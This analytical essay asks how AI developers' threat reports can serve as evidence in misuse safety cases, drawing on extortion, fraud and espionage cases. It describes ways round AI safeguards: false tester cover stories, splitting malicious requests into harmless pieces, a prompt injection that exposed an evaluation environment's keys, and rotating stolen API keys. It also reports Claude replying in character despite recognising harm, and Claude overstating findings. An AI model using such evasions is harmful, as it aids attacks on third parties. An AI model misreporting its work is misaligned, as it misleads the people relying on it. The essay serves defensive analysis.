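# AI developers' threat intelligence reports as evidence in safety cases

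## How threat reports are made and what a safety case asks of them

A threat intelligence report is a company's published account of malicious activity it has investigated. Security firms have issued such reports for many years, mostly about malware and hacked networks. Since February 2024, AI developers have issued them about their own models: OpenAI about ChatGPT, Anthropic about Claude, and Google and Microsoft as part of their security teams' wider work. A typical case describes the threat actor (the person or group behind the activity), what the actor wanted from the model, and the disruption (what the developer did to stop the operation).

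The same four companies also publish formal risk assessments, in which they state how much risk their models pose and why they consider it acceptable. Some are separate risk reports, and others are chapters of a system card, the document a developer publishes with a new model to describe its tests and safeguards. Company policies such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework set the terms for these assessments. The most important terms are the capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous ability at which the policy calls for stronger safeguards. A safety case is a risk assessment that takes the form of a structured argument, with evidence for each step.

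Much of the evidence in a risk assessment comes from tests before release. Threat reports are one of the few public sources on what people do with a model after release, so readers might expect risk assessments to draw on them. Companies say they use the findings, at least internally. OpenAI wrote in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) that its safety teams use information from disruptions to improve detection, model behaviour and threat modelling (describing who might cause which harm, by what route and with what help from AI). Outsiders can check this only where a later risk document shows that a finding was used.

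### The report series since 2024

Microsoft and OpenAI began the series with blog posts on 14 February 2024. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024) named five groups whose accounts the company had closed, two linked to China and one each to Iran, North Korea and Russia. The groups had mostly looked up public information, translated texts, looked for coding errors and run basic coding tasks. Microsoft's post gave the technical detail. SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft, OpenAI release new research on state-backed hackers’ use of AI models* (2024) reported that the two companies also set out principles for dealing with such users, including blocking accounts.

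Three months later, OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024) covered propaganda and concluded that OpenAI's services had not significantly increased the operators' audience. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2025) described China-based actors who appeared to have used models from OpenAI and another American laboratory. By June, OpenAI had taken down ten operations in three months, four of them probably Chinese, according to KIOS's *OpenAI takes down covert operations tied to China and other countries* (2025). In October 2025, OpenAI said it had disrupted over 40 networks since its threat reports began.

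Anthropic published its first threat report in March 2025, a year after OpenAI. Its *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) followed in August, and in November the company described GTG-1002, an espionage campaign it attributed to a state-sponsored group. Its latest collection, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), appeared in September 2026 and covers activity from December 2025 to August 2026 in seven areas: cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, scams and fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons, and distillation (the use of one model's outputs to train another).

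OpenAI's reporting in 2026 has been more piecemeal. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), published in February, is a set of case studies. *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), published in August, covers one operation, and *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October, covers two, one Russian and one Iranian. Microsoft has kept reporting on attackers from the victims' side. In July 2026 its threat intelligence team described a method of stealing data and delivering malware, which it calls CaptiveCrunch. Anthropic later identified a Russian espionage group that had used Claude while working in the same way.

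### How an investigation runs

An investigation needs a lead. Some leads come from the developer's own systems, such as classifiers, which are separate models that check users' messages and the main model's answers and block or flag dangerous content. Others come from outside. OpenAI found the five state-linked groups of 2024 with information from Microsoft. Anthropic used public reporting to find many accounts belonging to North Korean remote workers who had taken jobs at technology companies under false pretences, and then found more through private exchanges with other investigators.

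Next the investigators read the logs, most of which look ordinary. OpenAI describes a "gray zone" of requests, such as translating text, changing code or building a website, that may be innocent or abusive depending on who asks and why. One Russian-speaking malware developer in OpenAI's October 2025 report got refusals when he asked for malicious programs outright. He then asked for components that were harmless by themselves, and OpenAI believes he assembled them elsewhere. OpenAI therefore gives more weight to patterns of behaviour over time than to any single exchange.

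Investigators also link accounts by their patterns of use. A cluster of Korean-language accounts was active in the same narrow time windows, and each account seemed to be used for one task. In a Chinese-language cluster, someone had registered a ChatGPT account with an email address that had reportedly also sent phishing messages, and some of the code under development resembled malware that the security firms Volexity and Proofpoint had already described. An investigation can expand considerably at this stage. OpenAI began its August 2026 case with some AI-generated social media posts and ended up finding a supposed expert institute in Israel, a website of copied academic work and an index of national "sovereignty" that favored Russia.

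Developers choose their words most carefully when discussing attribution, the judgement about who is behind an operation. OpenAI noted that the Korean-language activity fitted what the security community knows of North Korean actors, but declined to make the attribution itself. Anthropic wrote that its attribution of the Russian espionage group was "consistent with public reporting" linking the actor to Midnight Blizzard, a known Russian hacking group. Neither statement is an identification. Anthropic gives every group it tracks a GTG (Generative Threat Group) number, so it can follow an actor without knowing who it is.

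The developer then bans the accounts and shares information with others, mainly indicators of compromise. These are technical traces, such as a domain or a file signature, that another company can use to recognise the same attacker. After an extortion case in 2025, Anthropic also began building a classifier for that type of activity and added a new detection method to its routine enforcement. In its 2026 response to the criminal group ShinyHunters, it also involved government authorities and victims. Operations can return after a ban. OpenAI's October 2025 report, for example, includes "Stop News", a Russian influence operation that had come back after an earlier disruption.

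Last, the developer decides which cases to publish and how much of each. Anthropic's 2025 report prints only simulated versions of the extortionist's instructions and ransom notes, with bracketed descriptions in place of commands, names and sums of money. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* pointed out that OpenAI did not disclose how many accounts its October 2026 cases involved. Developers probably withhold such details because working commands would help the next attacker and victims have a claim to privacy. Details of detection are probably sensitive too, because threat actors follow public discussion of detection. After months of online talk about em-dashes as a sign of AI writing, one scam network asked ChatGPT to remove them.

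Anyone judging the safeguards would want to know how many requests the model refused, how long the accounts ran before somebody noticed, and how many similar accounts the investigators looked at but took no action against. The case studies give such figures only occasionally, which makes the safeguards harder to judge.

### The limits of self-published cases

Developers choose cases because they are new or striking. Anthropic says its September 2026 cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel activity it has found. Readers therefore can't infer from such cases how common a kind of misuse is or how severe it usually is, though it is probably less severe than the reported cases.

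Undetected misuse has the opposite effect, because the reports omit it. The actors who do appear may be the careless ones. The Russian operatives in OpenAI's October 2026 report used ChatGPT mostly to write up their work for their superiors. *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (KJZZ, 2026) quotes Darren Linvill, who studies online influence operations at Clemson University, as saying that this shortcut "helped get them caught". A more disciplined group, or one that runs a model on its own machines, leaves nothing for OpenAI to find.

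An AI developer also sees little beyond its own platform. OpenAI acknowledged that it could not verify what the Russian-speaking malware developer did elsewhere, and has since noted that threat actors may use different models at different stages of their work. Operators' boasts are poor evidence of what they did elsewhere. CNA reported that some of the Russians behind the October 2026 case asked ChatGPT to find incidents they could take credit for.

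Finally, the company that holds the logs also selects the cases, words the conclusions and sells the product. It may gain commercially from looking vigilant, from showing that its model is powerful, or from showing that its model did little harm. OpenAI's estimate that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as others use it for scams may well be right, but it rests on data that only OpenAI holds. Outside confirmation helps where it exists. Trellix, Volexity and Proofpoint had each described activity that overlapped with OpenAI's cases of October 2025. A Peruvian news outlet reported that one of the school events that Russian operatives claimed to have engineered did take place, though its report doesn't show that they were behind it.

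### The argument of a misuse safety case

Safety cases come from older safety engineering. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) takes its definition from a UK Ministry of Defence standard, which describes a safety case as a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. The paper distinguishes two kinds of safety case for misuse. An inability case rests on the model being too weak to give dangerous help, even to someone who got past every protection. Once a model has the dangerous ability, the developer needs a control case, which rests on the protections.

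*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) sets out a detailed control case for an imaginary developer. The top claim is that the assistant, with its safeguards, does not raise expected large-scale harm above a threshold T. The assumed misuser is a novice with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. Only a project of more than two weeks counts as an attempt.

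The developer first measures how well its safeguards work. Experts write a set of harmful requests, and a red team with a financial incentive to get past the safeguards tries to obtain answers while the developer records how long it takes. Bans would keep interrupting this work, so the developer lets red-teamers keep their accounts and adds a time penalty for each ban they would have received. A separate team sets the penalty by trying to get around the identity checks meant to stop banned users from opening new accounts.

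These times go into an uplift model. Uplift is how much more an actor achieves with AI than the same actor would have achieved without it, and Clymer and colleagues express it as a difference in risk. For any scenario the yearly risk is

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the expected number of attempts in a year, D is the expected damage from a successful attempt, f(t) is the distribution of the time that misusers spend, and p(t) is the probability that an attempt succeeds after time t. Only p(t) changes between scenarios. The developer computes R for a world with the safeguarded assistant and for a world with no assistant, then takes the difference.

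In the calculation, safeguards act as a delay. A user who sends Q requests a day to an unprotected model needs r/Q days to send r requests. Safeguards raise this to r/Q + E(r) days, where E(r) is the time spent evading them. For example, if forty requests take ten days on the unprotected model and evasion takes another thirty, the user needs forty days to reach the chance of success he would otherwise have had after ten, and many users would have given up by then.

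After release, measurement continues and the red team keeps looking for ways around the safeguards, including methods sold on black markets. The developer promises to repair the safeguards or restrict access within a month of seeing the risk climb towards the threshold. To test whether a month is soon enough, Clymer and colleagues simulated a worst case in which someone finds a universal jailbreak, a method that gets a model to answer almost any prohibited question in a field. With their example numbers, the risk took three months to cross the threshold. They acknowledge that the one-month limit is arbitrary, that their uplift model is a toy model with very uncertain parameters, and that harms requiring only days or a handful of requests remain an open problem.

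This design makes little use of investigated cases of real misuse. Jailbreaks that the classifiers catch in live use go into retraining, but experts estimate the number of attempts, the damage and the time that misusers invest. Threat reports are an obvious place to look for corrections to at least some of those estimates.

### Where a finding touches the argument

Most misuse safety cases depend mainly on claims about what the model can do, who would misuse it, whether the safeguards hold, and whether the developer notices and stops misuse. A single field finding rarely bears on all four claims, and it can strengthen one while weakening another.

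The disclosure of February 2024 is a rare clear example of a threat report supporting a developer's claim about what its model can do. Earlier red-team work with outside experts had found that GPT-4 gave only limited, incremental help with malicious cyber tasks, and OpenAI judged the behaviour of the five groups consistent with that result. Anthropic's extortion case of August 2025 was evidence in the opposite direction. One criminal had used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, to carry out intrusions that may have affected at least 17 organisations in a month. The model executed steps in the attack as well as advising on them, which contradicts any risk assessment that treated it purely as an adviser. Successful misuse is also stronger evidence than failed misuse, because it proves that the model can do at least that much, whereas a run of weak attempts may only mean that the users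 lacked skill. A memo that a propagandist writes for his boss is almost no evidence about dangerous capability.

Threat report findings can more easily undermine a safety case's claim about who would misuse a model than confirm it. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that an attack's sophistication no longer reliably indicates who is behind it, because lone individuals were sustaining campaigns that would have needed many skilled people a year earlier. If that is right, a threat model that assumes only well-staffed groups can run such campaigns is out of date, and the expected number of attempts, in Clymer and colleagues' terms, goes up. Their own safety case concerns only novices, so it would need evidence about novices, and a report of another state espionage unit would not change it. An absence of reported cases also does little to support a claim about who would misuse a model, because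 much misuse may go undetected.

The claim that the safeguards hold usually combines several narrower claims, each stating that some protection stops or limits some kind of misuse. The model refused the Russian-speaking malware developer's direct requests, which supports the claim that refusals work against openly malicious requests. But it then supplied the components, which weakens any broader claim that the safeguards keep malware developers from getting useful help. The case is not evidence about the classifiers that guard against biological weapons, because they screen for different content. Reports of no misuse need similar care. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable and Mythos models and mentioned in the same sentence the safeguards that limit them. The safeguards may explain the finding, but so may a smaller number of users or misuse that went undetected.

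Some protections work by keeping people out. Trusted access programs, for example, give vetted users capabilities that a developer withholds from the public. Anthropic has seen criminals try to get in through these programs and through the vendors and evaluators around them. One group tried more than a dozen routes to a pre-release Claude model, and all of them failed. This is modest support for the access controls, though Anthropic could count only the attempts it saw.

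Every published case shows that the developer noticed misuse at least once, but not that it notices most misuse or notices it soon. The September 2026 cases include a political hacker who ran a campaign for a month entirely on stolen API keys, the credentials that let a customer's software use a model at the customer's expense. ShinyHunters affiliates used another stolen key for about three weeks. These cases expose a weakness in the example safety case, where bans deter misuse because identity checks make it hard to open another account. A thief with a customer's key does not open an account. His traffic looks like the customer's, and he can switch to another key when one stops working. The time penalty assumed for a ban would therefore be too high for him, making the risk estimate too low.

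### Evidence after release in the EU Code of Practice

European rules give this kind of evidence a formal role. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published on 10 July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed the whole code, while xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. That chapter applies to the most advanced models. Its signatories commit to modelling and estimating each systemic risk while they conduct post-market monitoring, which means gathering evidence on the model after release. They must then decide whether the risk is acceptable and whether to proceed, according to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu. A provider's report on a serious incident must include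 any pattern from its monitoring, including near misses, that it can reasonably connect with the incident. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* gives a two-day deadline for reporting a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

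## Cases of extortion, data theft and fraud

Evidence for the published cases comes mostly from the developers' own logs. Outsiders have confirmed only parts of these cases, even though crime for profit should be easier for them to confirm than most misuse of AI, because extortionists have to contact their victims and sellers of malicious software have to advertise.

### The extortion campaign of August 2025

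Anthropic's August 2025 report opens with an extortion campaign, which Anthropic labels GTG-2002, that a criminal ran through Claude Code. The campaign may have affected 17 or more organisations within about a month, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. The criminal stole their data and threatened to publish it, but did not lock their files as ransomware gangs usually do.

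The operator gave Claude Code a file of standing instructions containing a cover story (the user was a security tester working under official support contracts), preferred methods of attack and a scheme for ranking targets. Claude Code then scanned thousands of remote-access points for weaknesses and collected passwords inside the networks it entered. When antivirus software blocked a tool, Claude Code wrote a disguised version. It then sorted the stolen files, which included patient records, bank details and documents covered by US arms-export rules, and worked out how the operator could make money from them.

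The operator decided to commit extortion, invented the cover story and supplied the methods. Claude Code decided how to get into each network, which data to take and how to word the threats. It also read the victims' financial records to set the ransom, and it drew up "profit plans" that compared blackmailing the organisation with selling the data or threatening individuals named in it. Responsibility for the choice of victims is harder to assign, because Claude Code's scans produced the candidates and the operator's ranking scheme ordered them. Anthropic does not say how often the operator overruled the model, or whether he read each ransom note before it was sent.

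The logs are good evidence of Claude Code's part in the operation, since its commands and drafts passed through Anthropic's systems, but they are weaker evidence of the damage. Anthropic says the operation "potentially" affected the 17 organisations, names none of them and does not say whether anyone paid. The report also gives inconsistent figures for the demands. Its summary mentions some above $500,000, while its detailed account gives a range of $75,000 to $500,000 in Bitcoin. Readers can't resolve this discrepancy from the ransom notes, which are simulated.

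Anthropic also concluded that a single operator with AI can have the impact of a whole criminal team. This is plausible, given that the operator targeted seventeen organisations in a month, but it is an inference, and the report does not compare the operator with a similar criminal working without AI.

Anthropic mentions in passing that it discovered its first case, apparently this one, through ad hoc threat hunting, meaning that investigators searched for misuse without an automatic alert. If it was this case, a safety case written in mid-2025 could not have relied on routine monitoring to catch such a campaign early.

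### A ransomware seller who seemed unable to code

The same report describes GTG-5004, a seller based in Britain who used Claude to develop ransomware, software that encrypts a victim's files so that the attacker can charge for restoring them. The seller had been active on criminal forums since at least January 2025. The ransomware alone cost $400, a full kit with a control panel cost $800, and a tool for hiding programs from antivirus software cost $1,200. The seller claimed in advertisements that the products were for education and research only.

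Those advertisements, some of which Anthropic reproduced, are evidence from outside the logs. They show that somebody offered the products for sale, but not that anyone bought one or attacked a victim with it. Anthropic gives no number of buyers or victims. It did its own technical analysis of the ransomware and found it capable.

Anthropic inferred the seller's lack of skill from his conversations with Claude. He seemed unable to implement encryption or fix technical faults without Claude's help. A competent programmer in a hurry might ask for much of the same help, although Anthropic saw the whole history and can judge better than an outsider. If Anthropic is right, the case is evidence about novices, the group considered in Clymer and colleagues' example safety case. It still falls well short of the large-scale harm their threshold was meant to capture.

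Another malware developer in the report knew Windows well and left the coding to Claude. Samples of the malware appeared on VirusTotal, a public service that scans suspicious files, within two hours of Claude generating the code. The uploads came from Russia, Ukraine and the United Kingdom. Anthropic took this as a possible sign that the malware was in active use, but malware authors also upload their own files to see whether antivirus products recognise them.

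### Data theft by suspected ShinyHunters affiliates

The criminals in Anthropic's September 2026 report did more of their work through software suppliers, where one break-in can expose many organisations. Anthropic uses the label GTG-50014 for several groups of operators that it suspects are affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing data and demanding money not to leak it. It infers the affiliation from the groups' shared methods and aims, since each group had its own tools.

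Most of the intrusions began with a working password or key. One French-speaking operator ran a program on ten rented servers that downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for credentials that developers had left in the code. A second program collected access tokens for GitHub, a site where programmers store code. Most of this operator's confirmed breaches began with credentials that these two programs had found.

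Another affiliate broke into an online software provider and stole data belonging to roughly 200 of its customer organisations. The affiliate then copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens for over 40 corporate customers in about 34 hours. According to Anthropic, AI agents did nearly all the work. In a separate compromise, an attacker went from a single stolen developer token to full administrative control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. A third attack, on another software vendor, reached the data of thousands of customer organisations.

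The 2025 operator attacked 17 organisations one by one, whereas the 200 customers lost data through the breach of a single supplier. In a risk calculation, that breach counts as one successful attempt with unusually high damage, so the difference between the two figures does not show that AI-assisted crime grew twelvefold.

The operators typically gave Claude a general goal, such as finding out what a stolen credential could open, and left it to explore the system, write scripts and continue until it finished. They often did not understand the victim's systems. Anthropic says that across its 2026 cyber cases people still chose the targets, reviewed the results and decided how to make money from them. Claude had a smaller role in that last decision than in the 2025 extortion campaign, where it helped set the price. Anthropic also warns against treating autonomy as a measure of harm, because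 a human directed every step in several of the most serious compromises.

The reliability of these details depends on their source. The 34-hour and three-hour figures describe activity that Anthropic could follow in its logs, so they are probably sound. Other details rest only on the attackers' own claims. One group said it could control the charging current of electric-car chargers in customers' homes, and one attacker said he had collected rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 from two of his victims for reporting security flaws to them.

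Anthropic says it worked with victims on the response, so some of them must know what happened, but it identifies none. The press has not identified them either, and CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* repeats the main figures without confirmation from a victim. Security teams can at least look for the same attackers on their own networks, because Anthropic published indicators of compromise. Martin (2026), in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*, counted their publication as an advantage over OpenAI's reporting.

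### From hotel bookings to AI companies

GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking actor, attacked hotel booking and financial technology platforms. The actor took about 26 gigabytes of data from one victim and sought between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for it, through extortion or a sale on criminal forums. Anthropic does not say whether anyone paid.

The actor then turned to the AI industry. The actor fed malicious instructions to one AI vendor's automated evaluation environment, which caused it to expose the credentials it held. These included the vendor's API keys for models from several developers. The actor used the keys to continue attacking the vendor and unrelated targets at the same time. A follow-up campaign tried a slightly adjusted version of this method on about thirty AI companies in roughly four days.

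Anthropic calls this the clearest demonstration so far that criminals deliberately target the suppliers around AI models. The breach of the first vendor and the breadth of the follow-up campaign support that, but Anthropic does not report how many of the thirty companies the actor got into. The actor's stated goal was the pre-release Claude model, which he never reached. Anthropic is best able to know whether someone got into an unreleased model, but it also has the most to lose by admitting it. No outside source has confirmed that the actor failed to reach the model.

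### Why a ban does not stop a stolen key

Several of these cases involve stolen API keys. According to Anthropic, a thief can sell a stolen key or use it to run attacks at the owner's expense and under the owner's name. GTG-50020 automatically switched to a victim's keys as soon as it had them. The suspected ShinyHunters affiliate used one stolen key for three weeks, during which he compromised a French retail chain, probed an identity platform and continued an attack on a nonprofit.

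Banning the attacker's account doesn't disable a key stolen from a customer, and the developer can't simply ban a paying customer who has done nothing wrong. Somebody has to notice that part of the traffic isn't the customer's and cancel the key. The political hacker GTG-50029 made this harder with a tool that checked exposed keys and rotated among them, so his requests blended in with those of the keys' owners.

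Cancelling a stolen key may not help for long if the theft continues. In one scheme, criminals set up websites offering discounted access to several AI models and persuaded visitors to install software that stole their credentials. When a victim reset an account, the software stole the new login too. A related group, GTG-50021, sold cheap access to "Claude" but routed customers to another model. It also stole its customers' Anthropic credentials and sold them to other resellers.

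A criminal with a customer's stolen key can get past protections that depend on who the user is, such as bans and identity checks. The key alone does not get him past refusals and classifiers, which examine what he asks for and apply to the customer's traffic too. This finding therefore weakens a safety case that relies mainly on bans more than one that relies on classifiers. However, if the customer has special permissions, the key might give the criminal abilities that the public does not have.

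Anthropic says that in every instance the keys came from its customers' systems and that these actors did not compromise its own. This is reassuring about Anthropic's security but barely changes the risk assessment, because the misuse happens wherever the keys came from. The strength of the account controls also depends partly on how carefully thousands of customers protect their keys.

### Romance scams, false lawyers and dating apps

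Fraud requires a less capable model than hacking does, because it mostly needs fluent, persuasive text in the victim's language. OpenAI divides a typical scam into the "ping" that makes contact, the "zing" that stirs emotion and the "sting" that extracts money. Its February 2026 report traces two scams, both very likely from Cambodia, through these stages.

In the scam OpenAI calls "Date Bait", a fake dating agency advertised on social media to Indonesian men interested in golf, yachts and fine dining. The advertisements led to a chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist, which sent the men to Telegram. There the scammers mixed automated replies with messages that staff wrote using ChatGPT. A "mentor" pressed each man to pay for a series of tasks, each costing more than the last, and the scammers blocked him once he had sent as much as he could. At least one user gave his occupation as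 "scammer" when asking ChatGPT for tax advice. The scammers also used it for office work, such as translating between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking staff and writing daily reports on how much more money each target might send.

Material like this makes the intent unusually clear, but it is poor evidence of losses. OpenAI estimates that the network was likely defrauding hundreds of victims a month. It relied mainly on what the scammers typed, which suggested they were dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and taking thousands of dollars a day. Not every target pays, and staff reporting to a supervisor have reason to exaggerate. OpenAI says it could not verify the claims.

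The other scam, "False Witness", has the best outside confirmation of any of these cases. The scammers offered to recover money for people who had already lost it to fraud. They used ChatGPT to promote at least six fictitious law firms, to impersonate real lawyers and the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, and to make a fake New York bar membership card. They used it most often to translate messages to and from targets. They told some targets that they owed a 15 per cent "service fee" before they could receive their money. The FBI and at least one of the impersonated law firms issued public warnings about the scam, according to OpenAI, and the FBI warned that it particularly targeted the elderly.

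These warnings are good evidence that the scam was real and reached the public. The evidence of ChatGPT's role still comes from OpenAI's logs, and the suggestion that individual victims lost thousands of dollars comes from the scammers' own messages. The model's contribution may also have been replaceable, since other tools can translate. OpenAI judged that a scam's success depends significantly on how it reaches its targets, regardless of how it uses AI, and the targeted advertisements in "Date Bait" seem to have mattered a great deal.

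In 2025, Anthropic found a Telegram bot with more than 10,000 monthly users that offered tools for romance scams and advertised Claude as its emotionally intelligent model, though people still sent the messages. In Anthropic's largest fraud case, Claude held the conversations itself. By April 2026, a China-based studio tracked as GTG-15001 was using Claude this way on more than 20 dating apps while advertising the service as fully human. Over two weeks, Anthropic found more than 4,700 AI personas talking to at least 25,000 people. Claude produced roughly 2.36 million messages, an average of up to about 94 per person.

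About a quarter of the profiles belonged to real people, whom the studio paid to make video calls and follow users on social media so that the apps seemed genuine. Users spent in-app coins to keep matching and messaging. The studio's documents described an interface that switched on only while an app store was reviewing the app, which is strong evidence that the studio meant to deceive the stores.

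Anthropic's numbers of personas and people are more reliable than OpenAI's estimates of victims, because Anthropic could count conversations instead of relying on a scammer's boasts. However, these numbers measure only reach. Anthropic gives no figure for money lost, and some of the 25,000 people may never have paid anything.

The case also shows how safeguards that assess one conversation at a time can miss a deceptive scheme. The studio's instructions to Claude looked like those of an ordinary companion app, and no single exchange revealed the charging scheme or the wider deception. This limitation does not explain every failure, because in a small number of the exchanges Anthropic sampled, including some in which users disclosed serious illness or acute distress, Claude identified the harm in its reasoning and still replied in character.

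### What a criminal case can and cannot establish

A well-documented case can show that a kind of misuse has happened and that a particular safeguard failed to prevent it. Claude Code helped the extortionist, who had falsely claimed to be an authorised tester, and refusals did not protect the users of the dating apps. One such case refutes a claim that the safeguard always prevents that kind of misuse. The developer then has to repair the safeguard, narrow the claim or explain why another safeguard makes up for the failure.

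A single case cannot show how common the misuse is. Anthropic found one ransomware seller, but its users could include two such sellers or two hundred. Martin observed that security experts had largely applauded the September 2026 report, but that it included no broader figures on the scale of the misuse Anthropic was detecting.

The growing number of published cases does not establish a trend in crime either. More cases in 2026 than in 2025 might mean more crime, but they might equally mean more investigators or a greater willingness to publish. David Agranovich, who founded Meta's threat-disruption team and now works at Google, wrote in a post that Martin quoted that the public knows about these cases only because Anthropic investigated them. He added that companies will stop sharing such findings unless someone gives them a reason to continue.

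## Cases of state-linked espionage and influence operations

Outsiders usually have less to check when a developer reports state-linked espionage than when it reports extortion, because spies try to go unnoticed. Anyone can find the posts from an influence operation, but it is hard to tell whether they changed anybody's mind.

### The GTG-1002 campaign

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in Claude Code and traced it to a group it calls GTG-1002, which it believes with high confidence the Chinese state sponsors. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted roughly 30 organisations in several countries, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic says it confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions, including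 some at major technology companies and government agencies, but it gives no exact number and names no victims.

The operators built a framework that broke each attack into small technical tasks and gave them to several instances of Claude Code. Each task looked legitimate by itself, and the operators claimed to work for security firms testing defences. Claude surveyed the targets' systems, found and exploited weaknesses, tried out stolen credentials and sorted the stolen data by intelligence value. It mostly used open-source tools that security testers use. Claude also kept detailed records, and Anthropic saw signs that the group later passed its access on to other teams.

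Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the move from reconnaissance to attack, the use of stolen credentials and the final choice of data to take. In a blog post with the same title as the report, Anthropic said that people made perhaps four to six critical decisions per campaign.

The percentage depends heavily on what one counts. Anthropic says it analysed the pace, volume and pattern of the requests, but it does not publish the calculation. In one of the report's two examples, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. In the other, Claude worked for two to six hours and a person for five to twenty minutes. If each example's lower figures go together and its upper figures go together, the person supplied about 3 to 5 per cent of the working time.

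Neither example includes the time spent building the framework. CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* quotes Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, as saying that this was the hardest part of the system and took a lot of human work. He also said that Claude had to send its list of a target's systems to a person for review before it could start testing them. Klein thought the campaign would have taken a team of about ten without Claude. That would save a lot of labour for people who already know how to run such a campaign, but it doesn't mean that a beginner could have run it with Claude.

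Claude frequently overstated its findings and occasionally invented them, for example by reporting credentials that did not work or presenting public information as a secret discovery. The operators therefore had to check its results, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. A safety case could cite these errors as a limit on what the model could do in 2025, but it would need fresh evidence for each new model because developers are trying to make their models more reliable for everyone.

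The published accounts also contained errors. Anthropic's blog post first said that Claude had made thousands of requests per second. A day later, Anthropic corrected this to thousands of requests, often several per second. The corrected rate is still too fast for a person typing, but the error mattered because Anthropic had used the speed as evidence of autonomy. CyberScoop reported that the group had breached at least 30 organisations, but Anthropic had said only that the group had targeted about 30.

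Anthropic says it eventually detected the attack because the activity was sustained. It spent the next ten days mapping the operation, banning accounts as it found them and notifying affected organisations. This supports a claim that Anthropic can detect a large and busy campaign, but not a claim that it detects one before any harm occurs, because the group had already got into several networks. Anthropic doesn't say when the campaign began, so readers can't work out how long detection took.

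### Objections from security researchers

Critics complained mainly that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, wrote that the techniques were all off-the-shelf and already detectable, so the report gave defenders nothing to act on. A consultant quoted in The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* called the report "90% Flex 10% Value". BleepingComputer reported that it asked for technical information about the attacks and received no answer.

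Klein told CyberScoop that Anthropic had shared indicators with technology firms, research labs and others with which it has information-sharing agreements, but had not wanted to release them publicly. Private sharing can protect the organisations that receive the indicators, but it does not help other researchers check Anthropic's account.

Published indicators might have let other companies find the same attacker on their networks and test the attribution to China. They could not have confirmed the figure of 80 to 90 per cent, because a victim's records show which commands arrived but not whether a person or a model decided to send them. Somebody outside Anthropic would have to examine the company's logs to confirm that figure.

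Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the campaign but pointed out that nobody outside knew which tasks AI had accelerated, how often people had to step in or where the model had hallucinated. She wanted to see prompts, code samples and failures. A safety case would need much the same material to show how much the model, rather than the operators' skill, had made the campaign possible.

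Other researchers doubted the claim of autonomy itself. Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, asked in Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) why models would give attackers what they want 90 per cent of the time when everyone else gets flattery, refusals and nonsense. This partly misreads the figure, which measures Claude's share of the work, not its success rate. Claude could do most of the work and still do some of it badly, as it evidently did. But Tentler's wider doubt was reasonable, because legitimate security testers were reporting only incremental gains from AI at the time.

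Ars Technica also asked what use the automation was when so few of the attacks succeeded. A handful of successes out of 30 is hard to judge without a success rate for similar campaigns run by people. Even if that rate is poor, an attacker who needs little effort for each extra target can tolerate more failures. In the risk formula of Clymer and colleagues' example safety case, automation could raise the number of attempts even if it did not raise each attempt's chance of success.

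The attribution to China is based partly on evidence that Anthropic keeps private. Klein mentioned overlaps with the infrastructure and behaviour of earlier Chinese state groups, and a set of targets that would suit China's Ministry of State Security. The operators mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and seem to have stopped for a Chinese holiday. The office hours alone would be weak evidence, since many other workers in that time zone keep them.

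Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese state hackers would use an American model whose owner was likely to catch them. She suggested they wanted the publicity as a message to Washington. They may simply have found Claude Code more useful than the alternatives. If Saade is right about the publicity, the campaign is weak evidence of how state hackers behave when they want to stay hidden.

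Congress soon took up the campaign. On 26 November 2025, the House Committee on Homeland Security called the operation "partially autonomous" in *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025). That description fits Klein's account better than Anthropic's own phrase, "without substantial human intervention". Logan Graham of Anthropic testified at the hearing on 17 December, and the committee's record of it, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2025), includes a follow-up question to him from a member of Congress.

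### Two espionage groups in 2026

Anthropic gave defenders more information in September 2026, when it published indicators for GTG-20006, a Russian espionage operation. The operation mainly targeted Ukraine's government, armed forces and diplomats, along with companies that make military drones and their parts. Anthropic's count of more than 20 organisations includes some that appeared only in the actor's plans or reconnaissance. CyberScoop wrote that the campaign "hit" more than 20, which makes it sound as if the actor breached them all.

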